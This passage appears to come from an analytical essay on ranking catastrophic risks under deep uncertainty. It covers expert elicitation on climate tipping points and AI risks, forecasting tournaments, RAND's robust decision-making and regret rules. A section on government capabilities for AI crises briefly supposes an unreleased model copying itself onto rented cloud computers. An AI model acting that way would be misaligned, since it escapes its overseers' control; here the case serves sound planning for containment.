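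To combine the ranges for an event, Kriegler and colleagues used only those from the scientists who rated their own expertise on it most highly. They had no test scores with which to weight these scientists and didn't want to assume that all were equally good, so they let each weight vary between zero and twice an equal share, and chose the weights that gave the lowest result. For example, if four scientists give lower bounds of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, equal weights give 0.2. The lowest possible result is 0.05, which comes from giving the first two scientists half the weight each and the other two none.

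They then calculated a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. This bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound for any single event, and it can be much higher. For example, if five independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 41%. The events being assessed are not independent, so the scientists also estimated how much triggering one would change the chance of another.

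| Warming above the level of 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, least favourable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were close to 1 in nearly every case and so were uninformative, but the lower bounds are still useful. A government that would act on a 10% chance of a major tipping event doesn't need to know which value between 0.16 and 1 is right for 2–4°C of warming, because all of them are high enough. If the researchers had reported only the midpoint, 0.58, a critic could have proposed 0.3, and the argument would have been about two numbers that the evidence couldn't support.

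Even the lower bounds may be too high. The scientists volunteered, and the more worried ones may have been keener to take part. Asking about an event can also make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues reply that anyone with doubts could enter a lower bound of zero, and that many did, in 71% of cases for the least warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for the most. The answers also varied so widely that it is hard to believe the whole group was alarmist.

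Critics of elicitation say that it adds nothing to science unless data or theory confirm it. PIK, the Potsdam institute that led the work, reported that objection alongside the results and answered that such surveys summarise expert knowledge for people who have to make decisions. I accept that defence, provided the summary is kept current.

Lam and Majszak note that later research on how one tipping event could trigger another relied on this elicitation for the strength of those links. They were therefore based on judgements scientists made in 2005 and 2006.

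Some probabilities are reported less carefully. In spring 2026, some news reports gave the AMOC a 50% chance of shutting down. climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026) traced the confusion to a study that projected an average weakening of 51% by 2100, which is not a probability of shutdown. The 50% chance appears to have been a separate expert's judgement. Readers could not tell how that expert had reached it or how wide a range the expert would have given.

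### When overlapping ranges leave a ranking open

Ranges are more useful for showing that a danger passes a threshold than for ranking dangers. If one event has a range of 0.3 to 0.6 and another has a range of 0.05 to 0.2, the first is more likely whichever values in those ranges are right. If the ranges are 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4, they overlap, so we can't tell from the ranges alone which event is more likely.

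Experts sometimes know more than their ranges show. Suppose two events both depend on how fast the ocean warms. With fast warming their probabilities are 60% and 40%, and with slow warming they are 20% and 10%. The ranges overlap, yet the first event is more likely in both cases. Collecting a separate range for each event loses this information, but the organiser can recover it by also asking which event is more likely. Kriegler and colleagues asked their scientists to rank the tipping points directly by how sensitive each was to warming.

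Knowing which events are more probable is not enough to rank them by expected harm, because the harms also differ. A lasting El Niño and the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet each count as one event in the table of lower bounds, though they would do very different kinds of damage and over very different periods. Global Tipping Points' *Earth system tipping point risks* argues that the usual grid of impact against probability is unsuitable for tipping points, partly because one tipping point can set off others.

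### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) attempted such a ranking for AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. After each round, they saw how the others had answered and why.

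On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
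| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The severity scores hardly separate these risks. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but dangerous capabilities lead competitive dynamics by only 4.9 percentage points. Treating the two averages as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −2 to 12 points for that gap, so the order could easily be the other way round. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, with a rough interval of 2 to 15. That difference is probably real, although the two risks' own intervals overlap slightly. The results are therefore precise enough to separate the top of the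 list from the middle, but not to rank the top few risks.

These intervals also mean something different from the ranges in the climate study. They show how far the average might have moved if Saeri and colleagues had drawn another sample of similar experts, not how unsure the experts are about the world. If all AI specialists share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them will narrow the interval without correcting the mistake.

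Different groups of experts also rated different risks. About 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics. People may choose a field because it worries them. This would inflate every figure, and it would distort the ranking if some fields attract more worried people than others. When all the experts could pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

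The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable intangible damage, such as creating a "total surveillance state". A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Two experts could both answer 20% while one was thinking of an expensive cyberattack and the other of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples within a level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The category combines harms that a ranking needs to separate, as does the top impact score on the UK's risk grid.

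The European Food Safety Authority has a stricter standard for its own experts. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires a question to be defined so well that someone could, at least in principle, determine the true answer. "More than a million deaths by September 2030" meets that standard, but "Global breakdown of truth and trust", another of the study's examples, does not.

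The 18 figures also do not add up to a forecast for AI as a whole. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all happened together or not at all. The experts did not estimate this combined probability. Some of the categories also describe the same chain of events, since a race between companies could lead one of them to release a dangerous model that somebody then uses as a weapon. A funder who ranked the race, the release and the weapon use as separate entries would be counting one catastrophe three times.

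The column for pragmatic safeguards may be the most useful because it suggests where action might help. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, while environmental harm was still at 12%. But the experts had only the description "pragmatic and cost-effective" to go on, so each imagined a different set of safeguards.

### Specialists against superforecasters

Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts know about AI risk but have no record as forecasters. An earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, compared experts with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in previous forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in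 2023. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts on the subject | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

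The experts gave higher figures in every column, by a factor of 2 for nuclear catastrophe and 100 for extinction by an engineered pathogen. The order also depends on whom one asks. Superforecasters thought nuclear war the likeliest of these three causes of catastrophe, while the experts put AI first. Both groups put AI first for extinction. (Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a chance of roughly 3% that AI will cause extinction, which is the experts' figure alone.)

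The organisers hoped that debate would narrow the gap. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Because forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored for a long time, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This encourages participants to understand the other side but does not show which side is right. After months of argument, the gap on AI had barely changed.

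Josh Rosenberg and colleagues then brought together a smaller group, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, to read and debate for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The disagreement evidently came mainly from different expectations about how the world usually works, such as how quickly a new technology changes it, rather than from misunderstanding. Few of the facts that could settle this were expected to become known within the eight weeks.

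### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in 2025 and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Across the resolved questions on all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

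Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", found the same pattern in 18 months of newer forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

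The experts' scores don't show that they were also right about catastrophe. Forecasting a benchmark takes a sense of how fast models improve, while forecasting a catastrophe also takes a view on how people will use the models, how well defences will work and whether governments will intervene. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk. Company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison, but they also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, so they may have been accurate partly because progress happened to match their bias.

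The scores should still change some people's estimates. Imagine a superforecaster who in 2022 gave a 5% chance that AI able to break into well-protected networks would exist by 2030, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it did. Ignoring other routes, their overall estimate was 0.05%. The capability has now arrived, so that estimate should rise to about 1%, twenty times higher, even if their view of the second step hasn't changed. A superforecaster whose estimate was low because they thought defences were strong would have much less reason to change it. Organisers could make such corrections easy by asking forecasters for a separate estimate of each step.

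### Should governments use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their 2024 essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", considers three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is subjective judgement, and they regard the estimates it produces as feelings expressed as numbers.

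They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps, because overstating every tiny risk barely worsens a forecaster's score. The example of the 100 disasters supports this. They further argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine and dispute, and that a stranger's intuition is not such a reason.

Defenders of explicit numbers reply that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a $1 billion programme would eliminate the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. A government that considers only the money and rejects the programme acts as if the chance of the disaster were below 1 in 10,000. If officials leave that figure unstated, nobody can challenge it. Benford and colleagues similarly advise assessors always to try to express uncertainty as a probability, but allow them to give only bounds.

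This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't improve the estimates. It justifies asking officials what probability their choice implies, which is a much easier question than what the probability is. A superforecaster who estimates 0.38% and an expert who estimates 3% would both approve the $1 billion programme, so that decision doesn't depend on which of them is right. But their disagreement matters a great deal when choosing whether to spend the money to reduce the risk from AI or from nuclear war, and Delphi, debate and Cooke's weights can't currently resolve it.

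Narayanan and Kapoor advise adopting policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. Better security for hospitals and power grids would qualify, since ordinary criminals already attack them. A ban on training large models would fail this test because its drawbacks are so great that it makes sense only if the risk is high.

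## Robust decision-making: ranking responses instead of catastrophes

Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. A government that follows this advice ranks its possible responses instead of ranking catastrophes by likelihood or severity. It looks for robust responses, which do acceptably well across many scenarios, whatever the likelihood of each. Extra hospital capacity was a robust response in the bioterrorism example because it helped no matter which agent the attackers chose.

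Officials spend their budgets on responses, so ranking responses is closer to the decision they have to make than ranking catastrophes. It can also be easier to agree on. One minister may think an engineered pandemic is the greater danger and another may think a cyberattack on hospitals is, but both could vote for a reserve of trained nurses, who would be useful in either case.

The best-known method of this kind is robust decision-making, which the policy researcher Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND around 2000. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual approach, in which analysts agree on a best estimate of the future and then look for the plan that suits it best. People who disagree about the estimate argue about forecasts instead of plans, and a plan based on an estimate that turns out wrong may fail badly.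 Robust decision-making starts with a plan and uses a computer model to search for futures in which the plan would fail.

### A water plan in 200 futures

In 2006, *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* set out the method as a cycle that analysts repeat until they have a plan worth adopting. They frame the decision, run many cases through a model, find where the plan fails, compare the trade-offs of fixing it, and revise it. Lempert and colleagues describe how a Californian water agency went through these steps.

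The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan would meet rising demand over 25 years by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the agency had not considered climate change. In 2007, RAND began helping the agency revisit the plan. To frame the decision, the agency's managers and the people they served discussed their goals and what might keep them from meeting those goals. The agency decided to count the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

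RAND then ran the plan through a computer model 200 times. Each run combined different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and how well the agency met its own targets. The plan failed in about 120 runs. A statistical search traced the failures to three of six uncertain factors, which caused failure only when they occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less rain soaked into the region's aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

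Once the agency knew what would make the plan fail, it could look for ways to strengthen it. RAND compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, in which the agency would check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set limit, and act if it had.

| Plan | High-cost runs out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, fixed for 25 years | About 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly checks | About 30 |
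| The same, plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years | 25 |
| Fixed plan with every proposed improvement made early | Almost none |

The agency chose the third plan. Most of the gain came from the promise to check and adjust, which required no new construction at the start. The extra recycling and storage removed only about five more failures, and nobody had good enough cost data to judge whether they were worth the money, so RAND had to order the plans by how difficult they would be to carry out.

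RAND spread the 200 runs across the range of assumptions without weighting them by likelihood, so the plan's failure in 120 of them does not mean that it had a 60% chance of failing. The drop from 120 failures to 25 is also a result inside the model, and it would disappear if the model had left out whatever goes wrong in practice. The five-yearly checks work because a water shortage develops over years, but an engineered pandemic could spread around the world between two checks.

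### Describing the futures that break a plan

Analysts call the search for the conditions behind a plan's failures scenario discovery. The computer looks for a "box", a simple description such as "rainfall down by at least 10% and imports disrupted", that contains many of the failures and few of the successes. Two measures show how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

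density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

Suppose a plan fails in 120 of 500 runs. A box that holds 150 runs, 90 of them failures, has a coverage of 75% and a density of 60%. The analyst could shrink it to 40 runs, 36 of them failures. Density would rise to 90%, but coverage would fall to 30%, so the box would describe a real weakness but miss most of the failures. Analysts also prefer boxes with few conditions, because ministers can picture three more easily than sixteen.

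Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, examines a study of water supply in California's South Coast region that used 500 runs and 16 uncertain inputs. The researchers settled on two boxes, which together used only three of the inputs. In "Soft Landing" the region paid for water it turned out not to need, and in "Rapid Growth" it ran short. The boxes contained 75% of the plan's failures, but the plan failed in only 63% of the runs in "Soft Landing" and 61% of those in "Rapid Growth".

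A water agency can accept missing a quarter of the failures, but the omission is more dangerous for catastrophes because coverage counts every failure equally. If the missing quarter contained the few runs in which a million people died, the boxes would describe only the ordinary failures. Analysts can reduce this problem by counting only the deadliest outcomes as failures and searching again.

Unlike a climate storyline, which scientists can write before anyone proposes a response, a box describes the conditions in which one particular plan would fail, so a different plan produces different boxes. Storylines can still supply some of the futures for testing a plan. Helgeson points out that this method favours whichever plan the analysts start with, because they divide up the future according to what matters for that plan and may judge the alternatives less fairly. The usual remedy is to repeat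 the search from other starting plans, but officials then have several descriptions of the problem and must still decide which to trust.

### Insuring against an attack nobody could predict

The method has also helped with a decision about a catastrophe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed a law promising to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered the cover again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, members of Congress wanted to know whether it would save or cost taxpayers money, which seemed to depend on the chance of another huge attack.

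RAND modelled the question with 17 uncertain quantities and ran thousands of combinations of their values. The two quantities that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, about twice those of 2001, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The law saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that it would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. They would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

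Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are judging RAND's own work. They argue persuasively for the narrower point that the argument about the probability of an attack had obscured a more questionable assumption about Congress. However, the analysis compared two responses to one danger, so Congress could not have used it to decide whether to spend more on terrorism or on pandemics.

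The US government now uses similar methods for the Colorado River, whose basin supplies about 40 million people, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). The Bureau's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two tests for each proposed plan for running the reservoirs. Robustness analysis measures how well the plan meets its goals across a broad range of river flows, and vulnerability analysis identifies the flows in which it would probably fail. The Bureau preferred this approach to planning for an assumed level of risk, partly because the resulting rules would be needlessly strict or expensive if the river turned out fuller than assumed.

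For the final study, modellers simulated each option with 400 sequences of river flow (RiverWare, 2026). The government then adopted a ten-year framework with a broad operating range and will write later rules within that framework (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The method suits the Colorado well because engineers know how reservoirs respond to a given flow even when they cannot predict the flow.

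### Regret, and what one more scenario can do

After testing several responses, officials still need a rule for choosing among them. Many users of robust decision-making compare responses by regret, the gap between the result of a chosen response and the best result possible in the scenario that occurs:

regret = loss under the chosen response − smallest loss under any available response

Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes: a vaccine stockpile (A), protection for the power grid (B), or a general reserve of emergency crews and supplies (C). The table gives invented death tolls, in thousands, with the regret in brackets.

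| Programme | 1. Pandemic | 2. Attack on the grid | 3. Volcanic winter | 4. Pandemic spread by emergency crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vaccines | 10 (0) | 80 (70) | 80 (40) | 5 (0) |
| B, power grid | 90 (80) | 10 (0) | 85 (45) | 60 (55) |
| C, general reserve | 30 (20) | 30 (20) | 40 (0) | 90 (85) |

With only the first three scenarios on the list, the largest regrets are 70 for A, 80 for B and 20 for C. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible chooses C, the general reserve. Then somebody suggests the fourth scenario, in which the reserve's own crews carry an infection from town to town. The largest regrets become 70, 80 and 85, so the government chooses A, the vaccine stockpile, instead, although nobody has said how likely the fourth scenario is.

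Other rules treat the new scenario differently. Maximin picks the response whose worst case is least bad, as in Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle. Satisficing sets a limit on acceptable losses, here 50,000 deaths, and picks the response that keeps deaths within that limit in the most scenarios.

| Rule | Winner with three scenarios | Winner with four |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | C | A |
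| Maximin | C | A |
| Lowest average loss | C | A |
| Satisficing, limit of 50,000 deaths | C | C |

Satisficing still picks C because the general reserve does acceptably in three of the four scenarios, while the vaccines do so in only two. But if officials set the limit at 80,000 deaths, A and C tie on the first three scenarios, and A wins when the fourth is added.

Maximin and regret agree here, but they differ if the list includes a catastrophe that no programme would make less deadly. Suppose officials add an asteroid impact that would kill a million people whichever programme they buy. All three programmes now have the same worst case, so officials can no longer use maximin to choose between them. Each programme's regret in the asteroid scenario is zero, because no other choice would have saved more people, so the ranking by largest regret does not change. This is an advantage of regret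 for lists of catastrophes, which usually include some that no affordable programme could prevent.

For robust decision-making, Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what people would have to believe to prefer one option to another. This is better than letting the fourth scenario alone decide the choice. If one of the four scenarios will happen and the first three are equally likely, A has a lower expected loss than C only if the fourth has a probability above about 22%. Officials who cannot say whether its probability is 1% or 5% can therefore keep the general reserve, because both figures are far below that threshold.

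### Testing capabilities against AI crises

Nobody can simulate an AI system escaping human control as reliably as engineers can simulate a reservoir, so Mengesha and colleagues, who criticised the probability floor in the UK's risk assessment, replaced the computer model with human ratings. In their pilot, they try to identify what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises. They first build a library of scenarios covering four classes of threat, with three yes-or-no axes for each.

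| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated? | Is the harm tangible? | Has the AI improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological threats | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Is access to the AI concentrated? |
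| Cyber threats | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is access to the AI concentrated? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. In an older American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of government capabilities towards terrorism. Fixed axes make such a bias easier to see but do not remove it. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers chose the more severe, so their library leans towards the worst cases. Four classes of eight should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

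Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. In a crisis where an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, for instance, raters would consider who could detect it, who would be responsible and what legal power could shut the computers down. They give each capability three yes-or-no ratings, or gates:

- Applicable: the crisis creates a need for it.
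- Deployable: a competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation.
- Necessary: nothing else could realistically take its place.

Raters also score each capability's effectiveness (E) and side effects (X) from 1 to 3. They write down their reasons before scoring, and they judge a capability at the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know to use it and be able to. The scales are deliberately coarse because so few people took part.

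A government can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2. To see how the rules differ, suppose there are four scenarios, one of which threatens human extinction. A coordination team helps a little in all four without harming outsiders, and is irreplaceable in three. A power to cut off AI services is decisive and irreplaceable in two, where it has significant side effects, and irrelevant in the others. Both capabilities are irreplaceable in the extinction scenario.

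| Rule | Counts scenarios in which the capability | Coordination team | Cut-off power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps, without severe side effects | 4 | 2 |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | 0 | 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Helps, and costs only money and effort | 4 | 0 |
| Load-bearing | Helps, and has no substitute | 3 | 2 |
| Worst-case | Helps, and has no substitute, in an existential scenario | 1 | 1 |

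The name "no-regret" is misleading because the rule accepts side effects that the raters call significant and, unlike regret, does not compare a capability with the best alternative.

In the pilot, the capabilities ranked in nearly the same order under most rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost all of them. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions met the standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment rose to 32%, the highest share. In a library of 28 scenarios, 4% would be one scenario and 32% would be nine.

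Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if this pattern holds in a fuller study, a government could act before agreeing on how cautious to be. They suggest two fairly cheap first steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking the government's working relationships with AI companies and allies. Both would be useful in most of the crises this literature discusses.

The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks because the rules overlap. Four of the five accept any capability that helps at least partly, and only the fifth demands more. Counting scenarios this way favours measures that help a little in every scenario over measures that fully resolve one. A smallpox vaccine would score poorly, even though nothing could replace it in a smallpox outbreak.

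A ranking of single capabilities also leaves out how much the value of each depends on which others the government already has. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. A government that bought only the top three on the list might gain almost nothing in those scenarios. Biological scenarios required far fewer irreplaceable capabilities, and existing institutions could improvise more of what was needed.

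The researchers rightly treat their ranking as tentative. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings themselves instead of recruiting a panel of experts. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so the worst-case results have little support. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments for each complete set, and checking whether raters agreed would take more. The pilot also assumes a generally competent government and leaves out what each capability costs, so even a complete version would rank the capabilities without providing a budget.

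### Whether robustness hides probabilities

Lempert and his colleagues developed robust decision-making for situations in which nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) question whether the method really avoids relying on probabilities. They accept its basic appeal, which is that a plan that is best under one guess about the probabilities may be disastrous under other guesses that the evidence does not exclude. But almost every plan fails in some scenario, so failure counts against a plan only when it happens in many scenarios. To judge whether a plan fails in many scenarios, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one.

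If a plan does acceptably in k scenarios out of n, its score is k/n. This equals the plan's expected value if each scenario has a probability of 1/n, an acceptable result is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. Operations researchers had noticed this equivalence by 1972. Someone who ranks plans by this score is therefore choosing as if the scenarios were equally likely, whether or not they believe that.

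In the earlier example, with a limit of 50,000 deaths, the general reserve did acceptably in three scenarios out of four and the vaccines in two. Suppose an analyst divides the fourth scenario into three, according to the continent where the pandemic begins, and the losses are the same in each. The vaccines now rank above the reserve, because they do acceptably in four scenarios out of six and the reserve in three, even though the analyst has only described one scenario in more detail and has learned nothing new about pandemics.

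The largest-regret rule avoids this problem, because three copies of a scenario have the same largest regret as one, but a single extreme scenario can settle the choice. A lobbyist could therefore manipulate a count by splitting scenarios, or the largest regret by inventing one terrible case. Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, the make-up of their library determines the weighting.

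As a possible solution, Mogensen and Thorstad consider testing plans against many sets of probabilities instead of many scenarios. Some theories of imprecise probability hold that weak evidence justifies only a range of probabilities, and that no single set within the range is correct. Counting sets would then not amount to guessing which one is correct. They offer this reply cautiously, because writers in the field often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. If it does, weighting the sets by how likely each is to be correct produces a single probability again, so someone who is equally confident in 10% and 30% has in effect settled on 20%.

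The reply fails completely for plain scenarios, which most applications use. If the list of scenarios is complete and its entries do not overlap, exactly one of them will happen, so equal weights work just like equal probabilities. This objection is sound, but it applies to the rule used at the end and does not affect most of the cycle. The water agency found which three conditions would together defeat its plan without using any weights.

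Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust plan should be satisfactory in many cases rather than the best in many. They compare the choice to an election in which each set of probabilities casts a vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes with subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the combined policy appears on the ballot in two versions, its supporters may split 30–30, and taxes alone will win. If voters can instead approve every option they find acceptable, supporters of the combined policy can approve both versions, so neither loses support. Satisficing, or looking for a plan that is satisfactory in many cases, works like this second kind of election. This is useful because planners can always divide one policy into several versions.

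This defence works only if the standard of acceptability is fixed, but regret depends on which options are available. Suppose Plan P would lose 20 in one scenario and 60 in another, while Plan Q would lose 50 and 40. The largest regret is 20 for P and 30 for Q, so P wins. Somebody then proposes Plan R, which would lose 100 and 10. R's largest regret is 80, so nobody would choose it, but its smaller loss in the second scenario raises P's largest regret to 50 and leaves Q's at 30. Q now wins, although neither P nor Q has changed.

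Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit, especially for catastrophes. A planet too hot for life would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but the regret would be zero. They are right that regret is a poor definition of catastrophe, but it is still useful for deciding where money can make a difference, since a disaster that would be just as bad under every programme is no reason to choose one over another. A government could first set aside responses that exceed a fixed limit too often and then compare the regret of those that remain.

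### A rule of reason or a working procedure

Helgeson thinks these methods are valuable at an earlier stage of the decision, when people draw up the table of options and scenarios. Standard decision theory starts with a finished table and provides little guidance on how to make one. He suggests that making the table is a larger part of the difficulty under deep uncertainty, and that the applied methods provide practical advice on it. The water case supports him, because its most useful results, the three dangerous conditions and the five-yearly checks, did not come from a rule for choosing the best option.

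*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that robust decision-making is a procedure for institutions to follow and should not compete with expected value as a standard of what is right. A government might believe that the right choice is the one with the best expected result, yet still do better with a procedure that never calculates expected results. A full probability model of a deeply uncertain problem would be very expensive, and its results might depend on sparse data and familiar biases. The paper also answers the complaint that the method only restates old rules such as maximin. Those rules cover only the choice between options, while robust decision-making also covers how to build the model, look for new options and decide when to stop.

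Mogensen and Thorstad had already noted, however, that there is little evidence about how well these methods work over the long run. The methods are only a few decades old, and many of the decisions they inform will take longer than that to play out. Evidence that ordinary forecasting does badly under deep uncertainty does not show that these methods do better. The defence is most convincing for decisions like the water agency's, where managers can compare supply with demand every five years and correct their mistakes. Decision-makers will hardly ever get such feedback about a catastrophe that may happen once or never.

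The hidden weights do less harm when analysts publish them. Alongside the winning programme, analysts can name the scenario that decides the result and state how likely it would have to be to change the choice, such as the 22% for the fourth scenario. Critics can then dispute that figure or show that splitting a scenario in two would reverse the ranking. Neither check shows how the winning programme would perform in a scenario missing from the list.

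## The objection that possible catastrophes have no end

Every method described so far starts from a list of catastrophes, or of scenarios for testing responses, and somebody can always add to it. Critics give three arguments that this makes any ranking of the list untrustworthy.

People can invent hypotheses much faster than they can check them. Suppose a team writes ten new hypotheses a day, and a laboratory can test ten a year. After ten years the team has written 36,500 and the laboratory has tested 100, so the ranking covers only the 100 that somebody happened to pick. If an AI model wrote the hypotheses, the gap would be far wider.

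Imagined harm also has no upper limit. A storyteller can always add more victims, and if the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the wildest story has the highest expected harm and ranks first.

The third argument concerns catastrophes that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew when the evidence supported an unknown theory just as well. For two centuries, nearly all the evidence for Newton's theory of gravity also fitted Einstein's, which nobody had yet conceived. Philosophers of science call the possibility "none of the above" the catch-all hypothesis. It might outweigh every catastrophe on the list, because it has no content, and so nobody can work out how probable it makes any piece of evidence or how much harm would follow if it were true.

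Decisions about technology provide milder examples. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, its leaders did not consider climate change. The leaders therefore missed one of the best reasons for choosing water power over coal, as Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty*, and made a good choice only by luck.

### Pascal's mugging

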